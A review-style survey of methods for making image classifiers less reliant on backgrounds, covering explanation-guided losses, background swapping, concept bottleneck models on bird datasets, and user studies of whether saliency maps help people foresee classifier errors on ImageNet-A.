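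Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not always be confined to one region of the image. For example, if one hospital's scans are all slightly darker, the lesion is darker too. A network's relevance map could then fall entirely on the lesion while the network still used brightness to identify the hospital. Moving the relevance would not fix this, but a training method that happened to make the network less sensitive to brightness could help, even if the map stayed the same.

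### How heat can move without changing the answer

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, identify another way that relevance maps can change without the predictions changing. In a ResNet-50, each cell of the last layer contributes to every class score, and HiResCAM maps those contributions. The softmax depends only on differences between scores. Training can therefore add the same pattern to the maps of all classes without changing any probability.

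Here is a made-up case with two classes, in which training adds 4 to the cow's cells and subtracts 4 from the pasture's:

| Map | Cow's cells | Pasture's cells | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cow", before | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| "Camel", before | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "Cow", after | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| "Camel", after | 4 | −2 | 2 |

Fine-tuning moves most of the "cow" map from the pasture to the cow, but nothing about the decision changes. Subtracting the "camel" map from the "cow" map shows that, both before and after fine-tuning, the cow's cells favour "cow" over "camel" by 1 and the pasture's cells by 3. Setpal and Liu call such a difference a ContrastiveCAM.

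GALS trains a network by pulling its Grad-CAM maps towards maps from a model that handles both images and text. In some examples from a network trained this way, HiResCAM showed heat on the object, but the network predicted the class that went with the background, and ContrastiveCAM put most of the heat on the background. These examples were selected, so it's unclear how common the problem is.

Their measurements over whole test sets are more informative. They calculated the background's share of the heat in ContrastiveCAMs for several training methods. The table compares this share with accuracy on two datasets where the backgrounds change: Waterbirds with matching backgrounds in all training pictures, and the hard version of Spawrious, which has AI-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. EBL penalizes positive heat on the background, and context masking trains on pictures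 with the background hidden.

| Training method | Waterbirds, background heat | Waterbirds, accuracy | Spawrious, background heat | Spawrious, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.1% | 41.7% | 44.8% | 81.5% |
| GALS | 36.2% | 54.5% | 28.1% | 78.7% |
| EBL | 56.0% | 51.3% | 21.4% | 81.2% |
| Context masking | 22.5% | 61.7% | 48.1% | 78.5% |
| Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy | 12.9% | 73.3% | 14.9% | 87.5% |

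On Spawrious, EBL more than halved the share of relevance that fell on the background, but accuracy didn't improve. GALS also reduced that share, but accuracy fell. On Waterbirds, EBL raised both the background's share and accuracy, though accuracy varied by several points between runs. Setpal and Liu attribute the failures of older methods largely to unfaithful maps. That can't be the whole explanation, because on Spawrious the background's share fell without a gain in accuracy even in the maps they consider faithful.

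### Making background evidence costly

Their own method, in the last row, has both the lowest background heat and the highest accuracy. It changes the standard classification loss instead of adding a separate penalty. Let $C_k(u)$ be the contribution of cell $u$ to the correct class minus its contribution to class $k$. With $O$ for the object's cells and $B$ for the background's, Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy is

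$$\ell = \log\sum_k \exp\Big(-\sum_{u\in O} C_k(u) + \sum_{u\in B} |C_k(u)|\Big)$$

The standard loss contains $-C_k(u)$ for every cell, so a pasture that favours "cow" lowers it. The pasture raises the new loss whichever class it favours. With two classes, if the cow's cells favour "cow" by 2 and the pasture's cells favour it by 1, the pasture lowers the standard loss from 0.127 to 0.049 but raises the new loss from 0.127 to 0.313.

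The method needs masks only during training, and rough masks are enough. On ordinary photographs, the gain is much smaller than on Waterbirds. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.8% on ImageNet-BG, where the backgrounds are replaced, but fell from 82.9% to 81.9% on ImageNet. When the last layer's resolution was doubled, the method gained 2.1 points on ImageNet-BG and lost 1.1 on ImageNet, compared with an ordinary network of the same resolution.

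Setpal and Liu prove that a cell with a ContrastiveCAM of zero for every competing class has no influence on the prediction. They also apply this result to the region of the photograph beneath the cell, which doesn't follow. Wang and Lu's experiments suggest that much of the background's influence may already have moved into the object's cells by the last layer. The loss even encourages this, since it penalizes only the background's cells.

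Hard-ImageNet consists of 15 ImageNet classes whose surroundings are especially strong clues to the label. When a gray rectangle covered the object, an ordinary ResNet-50 still labeled 79.4% of the photographs correctly. Fine-tuning the network to place its relevance map on the object lowered this to 45.8%. The network then relied much less on the surroundings, but its accuracy was still far above the roughly 7% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the complete photographs fell from 95.8% to 91.4%.

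The method doesn't extend naturally to transformers, because attention mixes information between patches. This objection also applies to the maps of Chefer and colleagues, who worked only with transformers.

### A bound on the effect of a new background

In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical argument for training on explanations. Their method looks for tiny pixel changes that mislead the network, then trains the network to keep both its prediction and its Grad-CAM map stable under them. Other loss terms bring the map closer to a guide image and keep predictions and maps consistent on blends of two pictures from the same class.

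For one object $o$ on two backgrounds $b$ and $b'$, they derive a limit on the change in the output $f$:

$$\lVert f(o,b') - f(o,b)\rVert \le \lVert\nabla_b f\rVert\,\lVert b'-b\rVert + \frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert b'-b\rVert^2$$

The first term is small if the output barely responds to small changes in the background. The second is small if that response stays similar from one image to the next, with $\kappa$ measuring how fast the response can change. The derivation assumes that the object's pixels are separate from the background's and identical in both images, that the explanation is the gradient, and that the gradient varies smoothly. A stable prediction is desirable because the label is assumed to depend only on the object, though the inequality doesn't need this assumption.

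The bound is correct under these assumptions but probably too loose to be useful for a background swap. Half of a 224 by 224 colour photograph contains about 75,000 pixel values. If a swap typically changes each by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the squared distance is about 6,800. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the bound is informative only if $\kappa$ is below about 0.0003. Training stabilizes the network's Grad-CAM maps, not the gradient used in the proof, and only against changes of at most 0.02 per value. The paper's claim of "provably smaller output deviation" than ordinary adversarial training goes too far, because lowering an upper limit doesn't prove that the actual change is smaller.

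The default guide image is also a surprising choice, because it is a grayscale copy of the photograph. This removes the need to draw masks but gives high values to bright areas. For a husky in snow, the guide would pull the map towards the snow.

Chen and colleagues trained on one of four photo collections and tested on another, in all 12 combinations. The collections differ in much more than their backgrounds. Their method averaged 65.9% accuracy, against 61.5% for ordinary training and 63.6% for a method that only keeps gradients small, without a guide image. Human-made guides raised accuracy from 39.0% to 45.4% on one collection and from 46.6% to 56.8% on another, so it does seem to matter which part of the image the map is trained to highlight.

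### Changing the photographs instead

Training on random backgrounds, as Xiao and colleagues did with Mixed-Rand, attacks the correlation without involving a map. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* turns this into a method called AutoBackSwap, with three steps:

1. A small network learns to mark which squares of a 16 by 16 grid contain the object. For Waterbirds, one person labelled 287 images for this in a little over four hours.
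2. An image generator fills the hole that the object leaves in each background.
3. During training, the program rotates, resizes and shifts each object and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background.

The table compares worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50. Spurious Vehicles is an AI-generated dataset introduced with the method. The 2021 method by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg also alters backgrounds but needs an outline for every training image.

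| Method | Waterbirds, 95% matching | Waterbirds, 100% matching | Spawrious, hard | Spurious Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% | 51.3% | 9.5% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 4.8% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% | 64.3% | 87.2% |

AutoBackSwap's advantage over Group DRO is greatest when every training bird has a matching background, because Group DRO then has no birds on mismatched backgrounds to learn from, while AutoBackSwap creates them. A transformer trained with AutoBackSwap did almost as well, with 89.8%.

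The quality of the filled-in background hardly matters. Filling it with the average colour of the rest of the picture, instead of using a generator, lowered results by only about two points. Labels that marked too little of the bird worsened results far more than labels that marked too much, presumably because parts of the bird remained in the backgrounds.

Waterbirds is an easy test for this method because its test images are themselves collages. Setpal and Liu tried a simpler form of copying and pasting, which raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 41.7% to 90.6%, compared with 73.3% when they used their own loss. But it lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 72.8% on ImageNet-BG and from 81.5% to 43.0% on Spawrious.

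AutoBackSwap did improve results on Spawrious, so the details of the pasting must matter. Setpal and Liu added one collage per photograph and took its background only from other classes. AutoBackSwap trains entirely on collages, allows backgrounds from the object's own class and varies the object's size and position. Nobody has tested which of these differences is responsible. On Waterbirds, pasting and the new loss together reached 92.6%, slightly more than pasting alone, but on ImageNet-BG and Spawrious the new loss did better without pasting.

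## Concept-based classifiers on birds with changed backgrounds

Masks and relevance maps show where in an image a classifier gets its evidence. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts named attributes from the image, then predicts the species from those attributes alone. The idea is old, and *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it for modern networks. The attribute names don't establish what the classifier relies on, because a network could predict "black bill" from the forest behind the bird.

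With $x$ for the photograph, $\hat c$ for the attribute scores and $\hat y$ for the predicted species, the two steps are

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

For birds, $g$ is a large image network and $f$ is a single layer of weights. Here is one bird, a black-billed cuckoo, with invented numbers and only three attributes:

| Attribute | Score | Weight for black-billed cuckoo | Weight for yellow-billed cuckoo |
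|---|---|---|---|
| Black bill | 0.90 | 3 | −2 |
| Yellow bill | 0.10 | −2 | 3 |
| Brown back | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

The weighted sum of the scores is 3.45 for the black-billed cuckoo and −0.55 for the yellow-billed one. If these were the only two species, the softmax would give the correct one a probability of 98%. If the network had wrongly scored the bill 0.20 for black and 0.80 for yellow, the totals would be −0.05 and 2.95, and the prediction would be wrong. A user who looked at the bird could then correct the prediction by setting the black score to 1 and the yellow score to 0. Such corrections are a large part of the appeal of concept models, but they only make sense if the "black bill" score is based on the bill.

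Koh and colleagues used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that also supplied the birds for Waterbirds. Crowdworkers had labeled each photograph for 312 attributes but made many mistakes, so the researchers corrected the labels by majority vote within each species. If crowdworkers had marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, the researchers labeled every crow that way, even in photographs where the wings were hidden. They kept the 112 attributes that applied to at least ten species.

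They trained the two steps in three ways. In independent training, the species step learns from the true attributes. In sequential training, it learns from the attributes the first step predicts. Joint training trains both steps together to lower the species loss plus a weighted sum of the attribute losses, $L_Y + \lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}$, so the species labels can also change what the attribute scores respond to.

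### A forest path in training, a coffee shop in the test

To make TravelingBirds, Koh and colleagues pasted the CUB birds onto photographs from Places, a collection of scenes, with one kind of scene for each species. In training, all black-billed cuckoos might be on forest paths. For the test, they shuffled the pairing, so that the cuckoos ended up in coffee shops. These are the error rates, next to those of models that they trained and tested on ordinary CUB photographs:

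| Model | Species error, CUB | Species error, TravelingBirds | Attribute error, CUB | Attribute error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% | | |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The standard network is the most accurate on ordinary photographs, but when the backgrounds change it is the least accurate, by 13 to 14 points. The concept models still get about half of the birds with changed backgrounds wrong. Their attribute error of 7% amounts to about eight wrong attributes out of 112 for each bird, twice as many as on ordinary CUB.

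Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to species sharing attributes. Forest paths appear behind only one species, but a white belly occurs in many species and therefore in many settings, which weakens its link to any one of them. This is plausible, although in training the place still determines every attribute perfectly, because each species has a fixed list of attributes and its own kind of place. To use this, a network would have to associate each attribute with at least ten kinds of place, which is probably harder than learning what the attribute looks like.

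The advantage therefore depends on the attributes. An attribute found in only one species would correlate with the background as strongly as the species does. Koh and colleagues likewise don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. Their experiment didn't include a test on new collages that kept the training pairings of species and background, so we can't tell how much of the 48% error comes from shuffling the backgrounds and how much from the difficulty of recognising pasted birds.

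### Changing the background only in the test

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, trained their models on ordinary CUB photographs and changed the backgrounds only for testing. One was a concept embedding model, or CEM. For each attribute, a CEM computes a score $\hat p$ and two vectors, $v^+$ for "present" and $v^-$ for "absent", and passes on their mixture:

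$$\hat v = \hat p\,v^+ + (1-\hat p)\,v^-$$

The user sees the score, but the species step receives the whole vector, which can encode much more than the attribute's name. Cai and colleagues found that the CEM's vectors for the same bird often differed considerably between two backgrounds. Their model, RECEM, trains a separate branch to capture features unrelated to the attributes and pulls the vectors for the same attribute towards a common average. The table gives species accuracy.

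| Model | Ordinary CUB | Random scenes | Black background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic concept model | 74.2% | 59.0% | 59.1% |
| CEM | 79.0% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| RECEM | 79.8% | 64.1% | 65.0% |

RECEM is the most accurate on every background, but it loses 15.7 points on random scenes, slightly more than the basic model's 15.2. Black backgrounds lower accuracy almost as much as random scenes do. Most of the loss therefore comes from removing the familiar surroundings or from cutting out the bird, and little comes from a new scene that suggests another species.

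Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report much larger drops in *Bridging Vision and Language Concepts through Optimal Transport Semantic Flow*. They outlined each bird with a segmentation tool, left its pixels unchanged and replaced everything else with randomly recoloured noise. To make the comparison fairer, they rebuilt all the earlier models on the same pretrained vision transformer and used the same method to produce the concepts.

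| Model | Ordinary CUB | Noise background | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic concept model | 78.3% | 30.1% | 48.2 |
| CEM | 80.4% | 40.2% | 40.2 |
| DOT-CBM | 85.3% | 67.5% | 17.8 |
| OTF-CBM (proposed) | 89.9% | 82.0% | 7.9 |

All four models express their decisions in named concepts, but one loses six times as much accuracy as another when the background changes. The two that lose least match concepts to regions of the image instead of computing every score from one summary of the whole image. During training, OTF-CBM groups the image into regions and matches them to concept phrases. It can leave a region unmatched, and it penalizes matches for regions that look like background. Another network, trained on these matches, supplies the concept scores at test time.

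OTF-CBM's lead comes partly from a mechanism that reduces the background's influence, and probably also from extra training data that links parts of an object to words. The paper doesn't report how the model performs on noise backgrounds without these components. Noise also looks unlike any photograph, so it could disrupt a network that summarizes the whole image even if that network had never learned to link scenery with species. Testing with blurred or plain backgrounds might show whether this happened, but pasting each bird back into its own surroundings wouldn't.

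A result on another dataset raises doubts about the procedure. The labels in Places365, a set of scene photographs, describe the surroundings, such as "coffee shop". Yet OTF-CBM's accuracy fell only from 55.1% to 50.5% when Zhang, Dong and colleagues replaced the "background" with noise. They don't explain what they kept as the object in a picture of a coffee shop. The bird results don't have this problem, but neither they nor the RECEM results include a standard classifier for comparison, so we can't tell whether concepts helped.

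### Deleting the background concepts

If a concept-based classifier lists "lake" among the concepts behind a prediction, a user can delete that concept. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, using a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird has a matching background. Their concept scores come from CLIP, which measures how well a whole photograph fits a phrase. The Hoeffding model puts each score through its own curve, instead of multiplying it by a fixed weight, and adds the results. A concept can therefore have little effect until its score passes a threshold.

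The researchers manually sorted the concepts the model had selected. They counted "hooked seabird beak", "duck-like body", "gull-like body" and "tree-clinging-like body" as bird concepts, and "harbor", "lake", "sea", "tree" and a few textures as background. They then removed one group or the other, either by only setting its contributions to zero or by also retraining the model on the remaining concepts. The table gives the accuracy for each kind of bird on each background.

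| Concepts in use | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.6% | 58.0% | 89.3% | 34.9% |
| Bird only, not retrained | 100.0% | 97.7% | 36.1% | 11.7% |
| Bird only, retrained | 98.9% | 68.1% | 82.7% | 41.3% |
| Background only, retrained | 99.1% | 47.6% | 90.0% | 23.2% |

When only a few concepts remain and the model isn't retrained, it calls nearly everything a landbird, which Bénard and colleagues attribute to bad calibration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the waterbird total starts at −3, a duck-like body adds 2, a lake adds 2, and a positive total means "waterbird". A duck on a lake gets 1. Without the lake concept it gets −1, so the answer changes to "landbird" although the evidence from the body hasn't changed. Retraining can move the starting value to −1, which restores the correct answer. A drop in accuracy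 after deleting a concept can therefore reflect an unadjusted starting value as well as reliance on that concept.

The figures for an ordinary linear concept model are harder to believe. After Bénard and colleagues deleted its background concepts without retraining it, the model supposedly got every bird on a matching background right and every other bird wrong. A perfect detector of backgrounds would produce these figures, whereas a model with no signal would give the same answer for every picture. So either the figures must be wrong, or the researchers' explanation that the model had no useful signal left must be.

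Retraining the Hoeffding model on bird concepts alone raised accuracy on the two mismatched groups by 10.1 and 6.4 points. But the retrained model still recognised 82.7% of waterbirds on water and only 41.3% on land, so the paper goes much too far in concluding that bird concepts are sufficient for robust classification. The background must have influenced the model's answers through the scores for concepts such as "duck-like body". This is quite possible, because CLIP compares the phrase with the whole photograph, and ducks in captioned web pictures are usually on water.

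The background concepts also seem to carry information about the bird. A model that used only the background should get almost every landbird on water wrong, but the one with only background concepts got 47.6% right. Part of the reason may be that some textures sorted as background, such as "matted" and "lacelike", could describe feathers.

### Where a "wing colour" score comes from

A concept score can be unaffected by the background and still not measure the attribute it is named after. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, asked which part of the bird the scores depend on. They first compared the species-wide attribute lists that most concept models learn from with what crowdworkers marked in the individual photographs, and found that the two agree for only about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Concept models match the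 species-wide lists about 95% of the time. A network that reported only what the crowdworkers saw would match them much less often, so these models probably recognise the species and fill in its typical attributes, including ones that the photograph hides. Some of the disagreement comes from crowdworkers' mistakes, which a network could avoid, but restricting the comparison to the labels they were most certain of raised agreement only to about 84%.

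The attributes also can't account for all of the models' accuracy. When Saralajew and colleagues gave a classifier the crowdworkers' attributes for each photograph, it identified the correct species at most 37.5% of the time. A basic concept model reached 72.6% and a CEM 76.9%. To find the source of the additional accuracy, they restricted how much of the image could influence an attribute score and then tried to predict the species from the scores alone.

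| Area behind each score | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Much of the information about the species evidently comes from outside any small patch. It is more likely to come from other parts of the bird than from the scenery, because a small patch excludes most of the bird and the photographs were cropped to the bird's bounding box. The attribute accuracies show that very small patches also make attributes such as shape or pattern harder to predict.

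In the version with 33-pixel patches, each score can be traced to one place in the image. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether that place lay near the part named in the attribute, allowing an error of 15% of the bounding box's diagonal. It was close enough for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes. The network mostly predicted wing, body and tail attributes from the head. A bird's head is a good clue to its species, and when all birds of a species share the same labels, the species determines the labelled wing colour. When they trained the network on labels for individual photographs instead, the match rate was 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but still only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

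They couldn't trace a CEM's scores in this way, so they blurred the relevant part of the bird and measured how far the attribute's score fell. The average drop was 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.017 when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user who looked only at the attribute scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

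A "wing colour" score often doesn't come from the wing, at least in models trained on species-wide labels. This also undermines corrections by users, because someone who inspects the wing and changes the score is in effect changing what the species step uses as information about the head.

### When the attributes themselves change

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, asked more generally whether concept models are more stable than standard ones. They compared a ResNet-50 with a concept model built on the same pretrained network, using pictures from an image generator. They changed the pictures by adding noise to the generator's input or switching up to five of its attributes on or off, and counted how often the predicted label changed.

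On artificial CUB birds, the concept model changed its answer more often than the other model at every strength of both kinds of change. After correction for the number of comparisons, the difference was statistically significant only when five attributes were switched. On RIVAL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes, both models hardly ever changed their answers. In deliberate attacks on the bird classifiers, the concept model withstood attacks on the generator's input better than the other model and attacks on its attributes worse.

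These results count against the idea that concepts make a classifier robust in general, but they don't contradict the results on TravelingBirds, because none of these changes is a background swap. A changed answer also isn't always a mistake. If the generator turns a black bill yellow, the picture may show a different species, and a model that relies on bill colour should respond to the change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured stability without a correct label for the changed picture, and they tested only concept models added to a trained network.

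### What a background swap can reveal about a concept

Pasting a bird onto another background doesn't change the colour of its wing. The background effect on the score $s_j$ of an attribute,

$$\delta_j = s_j(o,b) - s_j(o,b')$$

should be near zero for every attribute of the bird. A large $\delta_j$ shows that the score depends on something other than the bird, provided that a swap to a similar background doesn't have the same effect. A $\delta_j$ near zero is much less informative, as three invented "black wing" scores show:

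| What the score depends on | Forest path | Coffee shop | Forest path, wing blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| The forest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| The head | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Swapping the background can show whether an attribute's score depends on the forest, but not whether it depends on the bird's wing or its head. Testing that requires changing the bird itself, such as by blurring one part. The effect of the swap also has to be evaluated one attribute at a time. Koh and colleagues average the attribute error on TravelingBirds over all 112 attributes, and an average of 7% could hide a few attributes that depend almost entirely on the scenery.

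In a concept embedding model (CEM), changing the background can change the predicted species even if every concept score stays the same, because the background may alter the vectors behind the scores. This can't happen in a basic concept model, which predicts the species from the scores alone. By contrast with the scores for a bird's features, the score for a background concept such as "lake" should fall when the lake is removed and stay the same when a different bird is placed on the same water.

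## Whether explanations help people foresee errors on ImageNet-A

A heatmap or a set of example images is useful to people only if it helps them judge what the classifier will do. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) tested whether such explanations help, using photographs from ImageNet-A. Participants saw a photograph with two labels, one of them correct, and guessed which one a ResNet-50 had chosen.

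The researchers picked 30 of ImageNet-A's 200 classes and used three photographs for each. Two came from ordinary ImageNet, one that ResNet-50 had classified correctly and one that it had misclassified. The third came from ImageNet-A, and ResNet-50 had misclassified it too, since that dataset excludes images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. Each photograph had two possible labels, the correct class and an alternative. For misclassified photographs, the alternative was the class ResNet-50 had predicted, such as "vacuum" for the accordion from ordinary ImageNet and "breastplate" for the one from ImageNet-A. For correctly classified photographs, it was the class that ResNet-50 most often confuses with the right one. The researchers had to drop one misclassified photograph from ordinary ImageNet, which left 89 trials.

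The 160 participants formed four groups of 40, who saw no explanation, saliency maps, example images, or both.

### Choosing examples and maps by Bayesian teaching

Both kinds of explanation came from Bayesian teaching, in which a "teacher" program selects whatever would lead a model of the learner to the intended conclusion. Here the conclusion is the classifier's answer $c$ for the photograph $x$, whether or not that answer is right. For a set of examples $D$, the rule is

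$$P_{\text{teacher}}(D \mid c, x) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(c \mid x, D)$$

Folke and colleagues built the learner, which stands in for the human, from a ResNet-50 with a new last layer that chooses between the two labels and allows for uncertainty in its weights. For each trial they drew 200 candidate sets of four training images, two per label, and used the first set that led the learner to give the classifier's answer a probability above 0.8. In the dropped trial, none of the candidate sets met this threshold.

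For the maps, the teacher selects pixels instead of whole images. The program covers the photograph with 1,000 random masks $m_i$, records the probability $Q_i$ that ResNet-50 gives to $c$ each time, and averages the masks with those probabilities as weights:

$$\text{map} = \frac{\sum_i m_i Q_i}{\sum_i Q_i}$$

Suppose there are only two masks, with invented numbers. One leaves the sky visible and gives a probability of 0.6, and the other leaves the animal visible and gives 0.2. The sky then scores 0.75 on the map and the animal 0.25. The method is related to occlusion and LIME. Folke and colleagues didn't check the maps against a background swap, so the maps' faithfulness is an assumption.

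The maps and examples depend on the classifier's answer, so they contain clues to what participants had to predict. In practice, a user normally sees the answer and has to decide whether it is right. With ImageNet-A, the photograph is often enough for that, because people easily recognize these objects. The experiment therefore measures how well people understand the classifier, and is weaker evidence of how many mistakes a human supervisor would catch.

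### From coefficients to probabilities

Folke and colleagues report their results as the coefficients of a logistic regression. The relevant coefficients add up to a value $\eta$, the log-odds of predicting the classifier's answer, and the probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

The starting value for an ImageNet-A image without an explanation is −1.06. Maps add 1.01 and examples add 0.46. Showing both adds 0.94, which is 0.53 less than the sum of their separate effects.

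| Explanation | Log-odds for an ImageNet-A image | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.06 | 26% |
| Maps | −1.06 + 1.01 = −0.05 | 49% |
| Examples | −1.06 + 0.46 = −0.60 | 35% |
| Both | −1.06 + 1.01 + 0.46 − 0.53 = −0.12 | 47% |

The other two kinds of image have their own adjustments. For a correctly classified image with a map, the sum is −1.06 + 4.64 + 1.01 − 1.71 = 2.88, which gives 95%. The full set of probabilities is:

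| Explanation | Correctly classified | Ordinary errors | ImageNet-A errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 27% | 26% |
| Maps | 95% | 44% | 49% |
| Examples | 88% | 32% | 35% |
| Both | 88% | 39% | 47% |

These figures are for a typical participant and a typical class. The paper says maps improved predictions on ImageNet-A about four times as much as examples did, but its coefficients imply little more than twice as much (23 points against 10).

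Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the classifier would be right. With explanation maps, they foresaw only half of its errors on ImageNet-A, which is chance level. They weren't guessing throughout, because the same group correctly judged 95% of the images that the classifier got right.

The value of the maps also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. In this experiment it was wrong on two thirds of the images. Maps improved predictions by 16.3 points on ordinary errors and worsened them by 2.6 points on correct answers, so they would help overall only if the classifier were wrong on more than about one image in seven. Examples improved predictions by 4.6 points on ordinary errors and worsened them by 8.9 points on correct answers, so they would help overall only if it were wrong on more than about two images in three.

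### Better informed or more suspicious

People predicted an error for 49% of the ImageNet-A images with maps, compared with 26% without maps. They also wrongly predicted an error for 5% of the correctly classified images with maps, compared with 3% without. Both rates roughly doubled, which could happen if maps made people more suspicious of the classifier without helping them identify which images it got wrong.

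A simple model of pure suspicion multiplies the odds of choosing the incorrect label by the same factor for every image. The coefficients give these factors, relative to the group without explanations:

| Explanation | Correctly classified | Ordinary errors | ImageNet-A errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Examples | 4.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Both | 5.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

For maps, the first two factors are almost equal, so suspicion alone could explain the gain on ordinary errors. The higher factor on ImageNet-A may reflect real information, but judging by the published standard errors, it exceeds the factor for correct answers by at most about 1.4 standard errors. Examples did worse than suspicion alone would, because they raised the odds of choosing the incorrect label most when the classifier was right, even though the program had picked them to lead the learner to the right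 answer.

This comparison depends on the model's assumption that suspicion acts on the odds in this way, which might not be true. People may also have had little reason to choose the second label for a correctly classified image, because the researchers picked that label to suit the class rather than the particular photograph.

A larger experiment by the same group had similar results. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, gave 631 people a similar task with ordinary ImageNet photographs, again with twice as many errors as correct answers. People who saw maps and well-chosen examples predicted 44.0% of the errors and 78.9% of the correct answers, compared with 32.5% and 85.3% for those who saw neither. Across all the groups, maps multiplied the odds of choosing the incorrect label by about 1.5 when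 the classifier was wrong and by about 1.8 when it was right. On this measure, the maps did not help people tell errors from correct answers.

Yang, Vong and colleagues use the term "belief projection" for people's tendency to expect the classifier to see what they see. The more familiar the two classes were, the more people expected a correct answer, and maps weakened this tendency. This helps somebody who trusts a classifier too much, even if it doesn't show which photographs the classifier is likely to get wrong.

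Familiarity may also explain why examples hurt performance in the ImageNet-A experiment. In the larger study, examples helped people predict correct answers for unfamiliar classes but hurt their predictions of correct answers for familiar ones. People who were already right 97% of the time probably knew the objects well.

### Do people read the map?

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) showed the same 89 images to new participants, 41 without maps and 46 with them. Maps raised the accuracy of participants' predictions by 14 points when the classifier was wrong and lowered it by about 3 points when it was right. The researchers treated all errors alike because their pilot work had found no clear difference between ImageNet-A errors and ordinary ones.

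That casts doubt on Folke and colleagues' conclusion that maps helped significantly more on ImageNet-A than on ordinary errors. They suggest that the classifier uses stranger features on ImageNet-A, but they didn't measure this. The gap between 49% and 44% comes from about 30 images of each kind, and might not appear with another 30.

The 2022 experiment offers better evidence that people respond to what a map highlights. Other participants outlined the region that they thought mattered for each label. The researchers then assumed that a reader favours the label whose outlined region looks more like the map. With $s_c$ for the similarity between the map and the region outlined for label $c$, and $P(c \mid x)$ for how often people chose that label without a map, the model is

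$$P(c \mid \text{map}, x) \propto P(c \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda(1-s_c)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly similarity counts. For one photograph, people without a map leaned towards "toaster" as the classifier's answer, and the map moved them to "quill", which was correct. Over all 89 images, the model's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with people's success rates, and it fitted their answers better than a model that ignored the maps.

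However, the model that ignores the maps allows for no effect from them. A fairer comparison would be a model that adds the same amount of suspicion to every image, which could also outperform the one that ignores the maps. Yang, Folke and Shafto also report that maps made predictions worse on 33 of the 89 images. This doesn't show that the maps do more than raise suspicion, because suspicion alone would make predictions worse on the 30 images that the classifier got right.

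A map unrelated to the classifier would be a good control. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,150 people that included such a control. One group saw maps of what stands out in the photograph, computed without reference to the classifier, and predicted the classifier's answers less well than people who saw no map. So what a map highlights can affect people's predictions, at least when it is misleading. Nobody seems to have run this control on ImageNet-A.

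### Sixty-eight user studies and newer evidence

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that included a group or condition without explanations, 55.3% found a benefit, 70.2% found no effect and 29.8% found harm in at least one comparison. The figures overlap because one study can report several outcomes, and they don't account for effect size. Only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of how well people performed.

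Maps helped people predict or judge the classifier mainly when it was wrong, but helped them label the image themselves only when it was right. The first finding matches the ImageNet-A experiment but isn't fully independent of it, because two of the handful of studies Müller cites for it are the 2021 and 2022 experiments on the same 89 images. The review also describes the ImageNet-A images as "adversarial attacks", although nobody had altered them.

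Evidence on background cues is mixed. Müller concludes that maps help people understand errors caused by spurious correlations, but not errors caused by two classes looking alike. But in one of the reviewed experiments, by Shen and Huang (2020), maps made people worse at guessing which wrong label the classifier gave when the error came from a correlation with the background. A map can show that the classifier used the sky without showing which label the sky made more likely.

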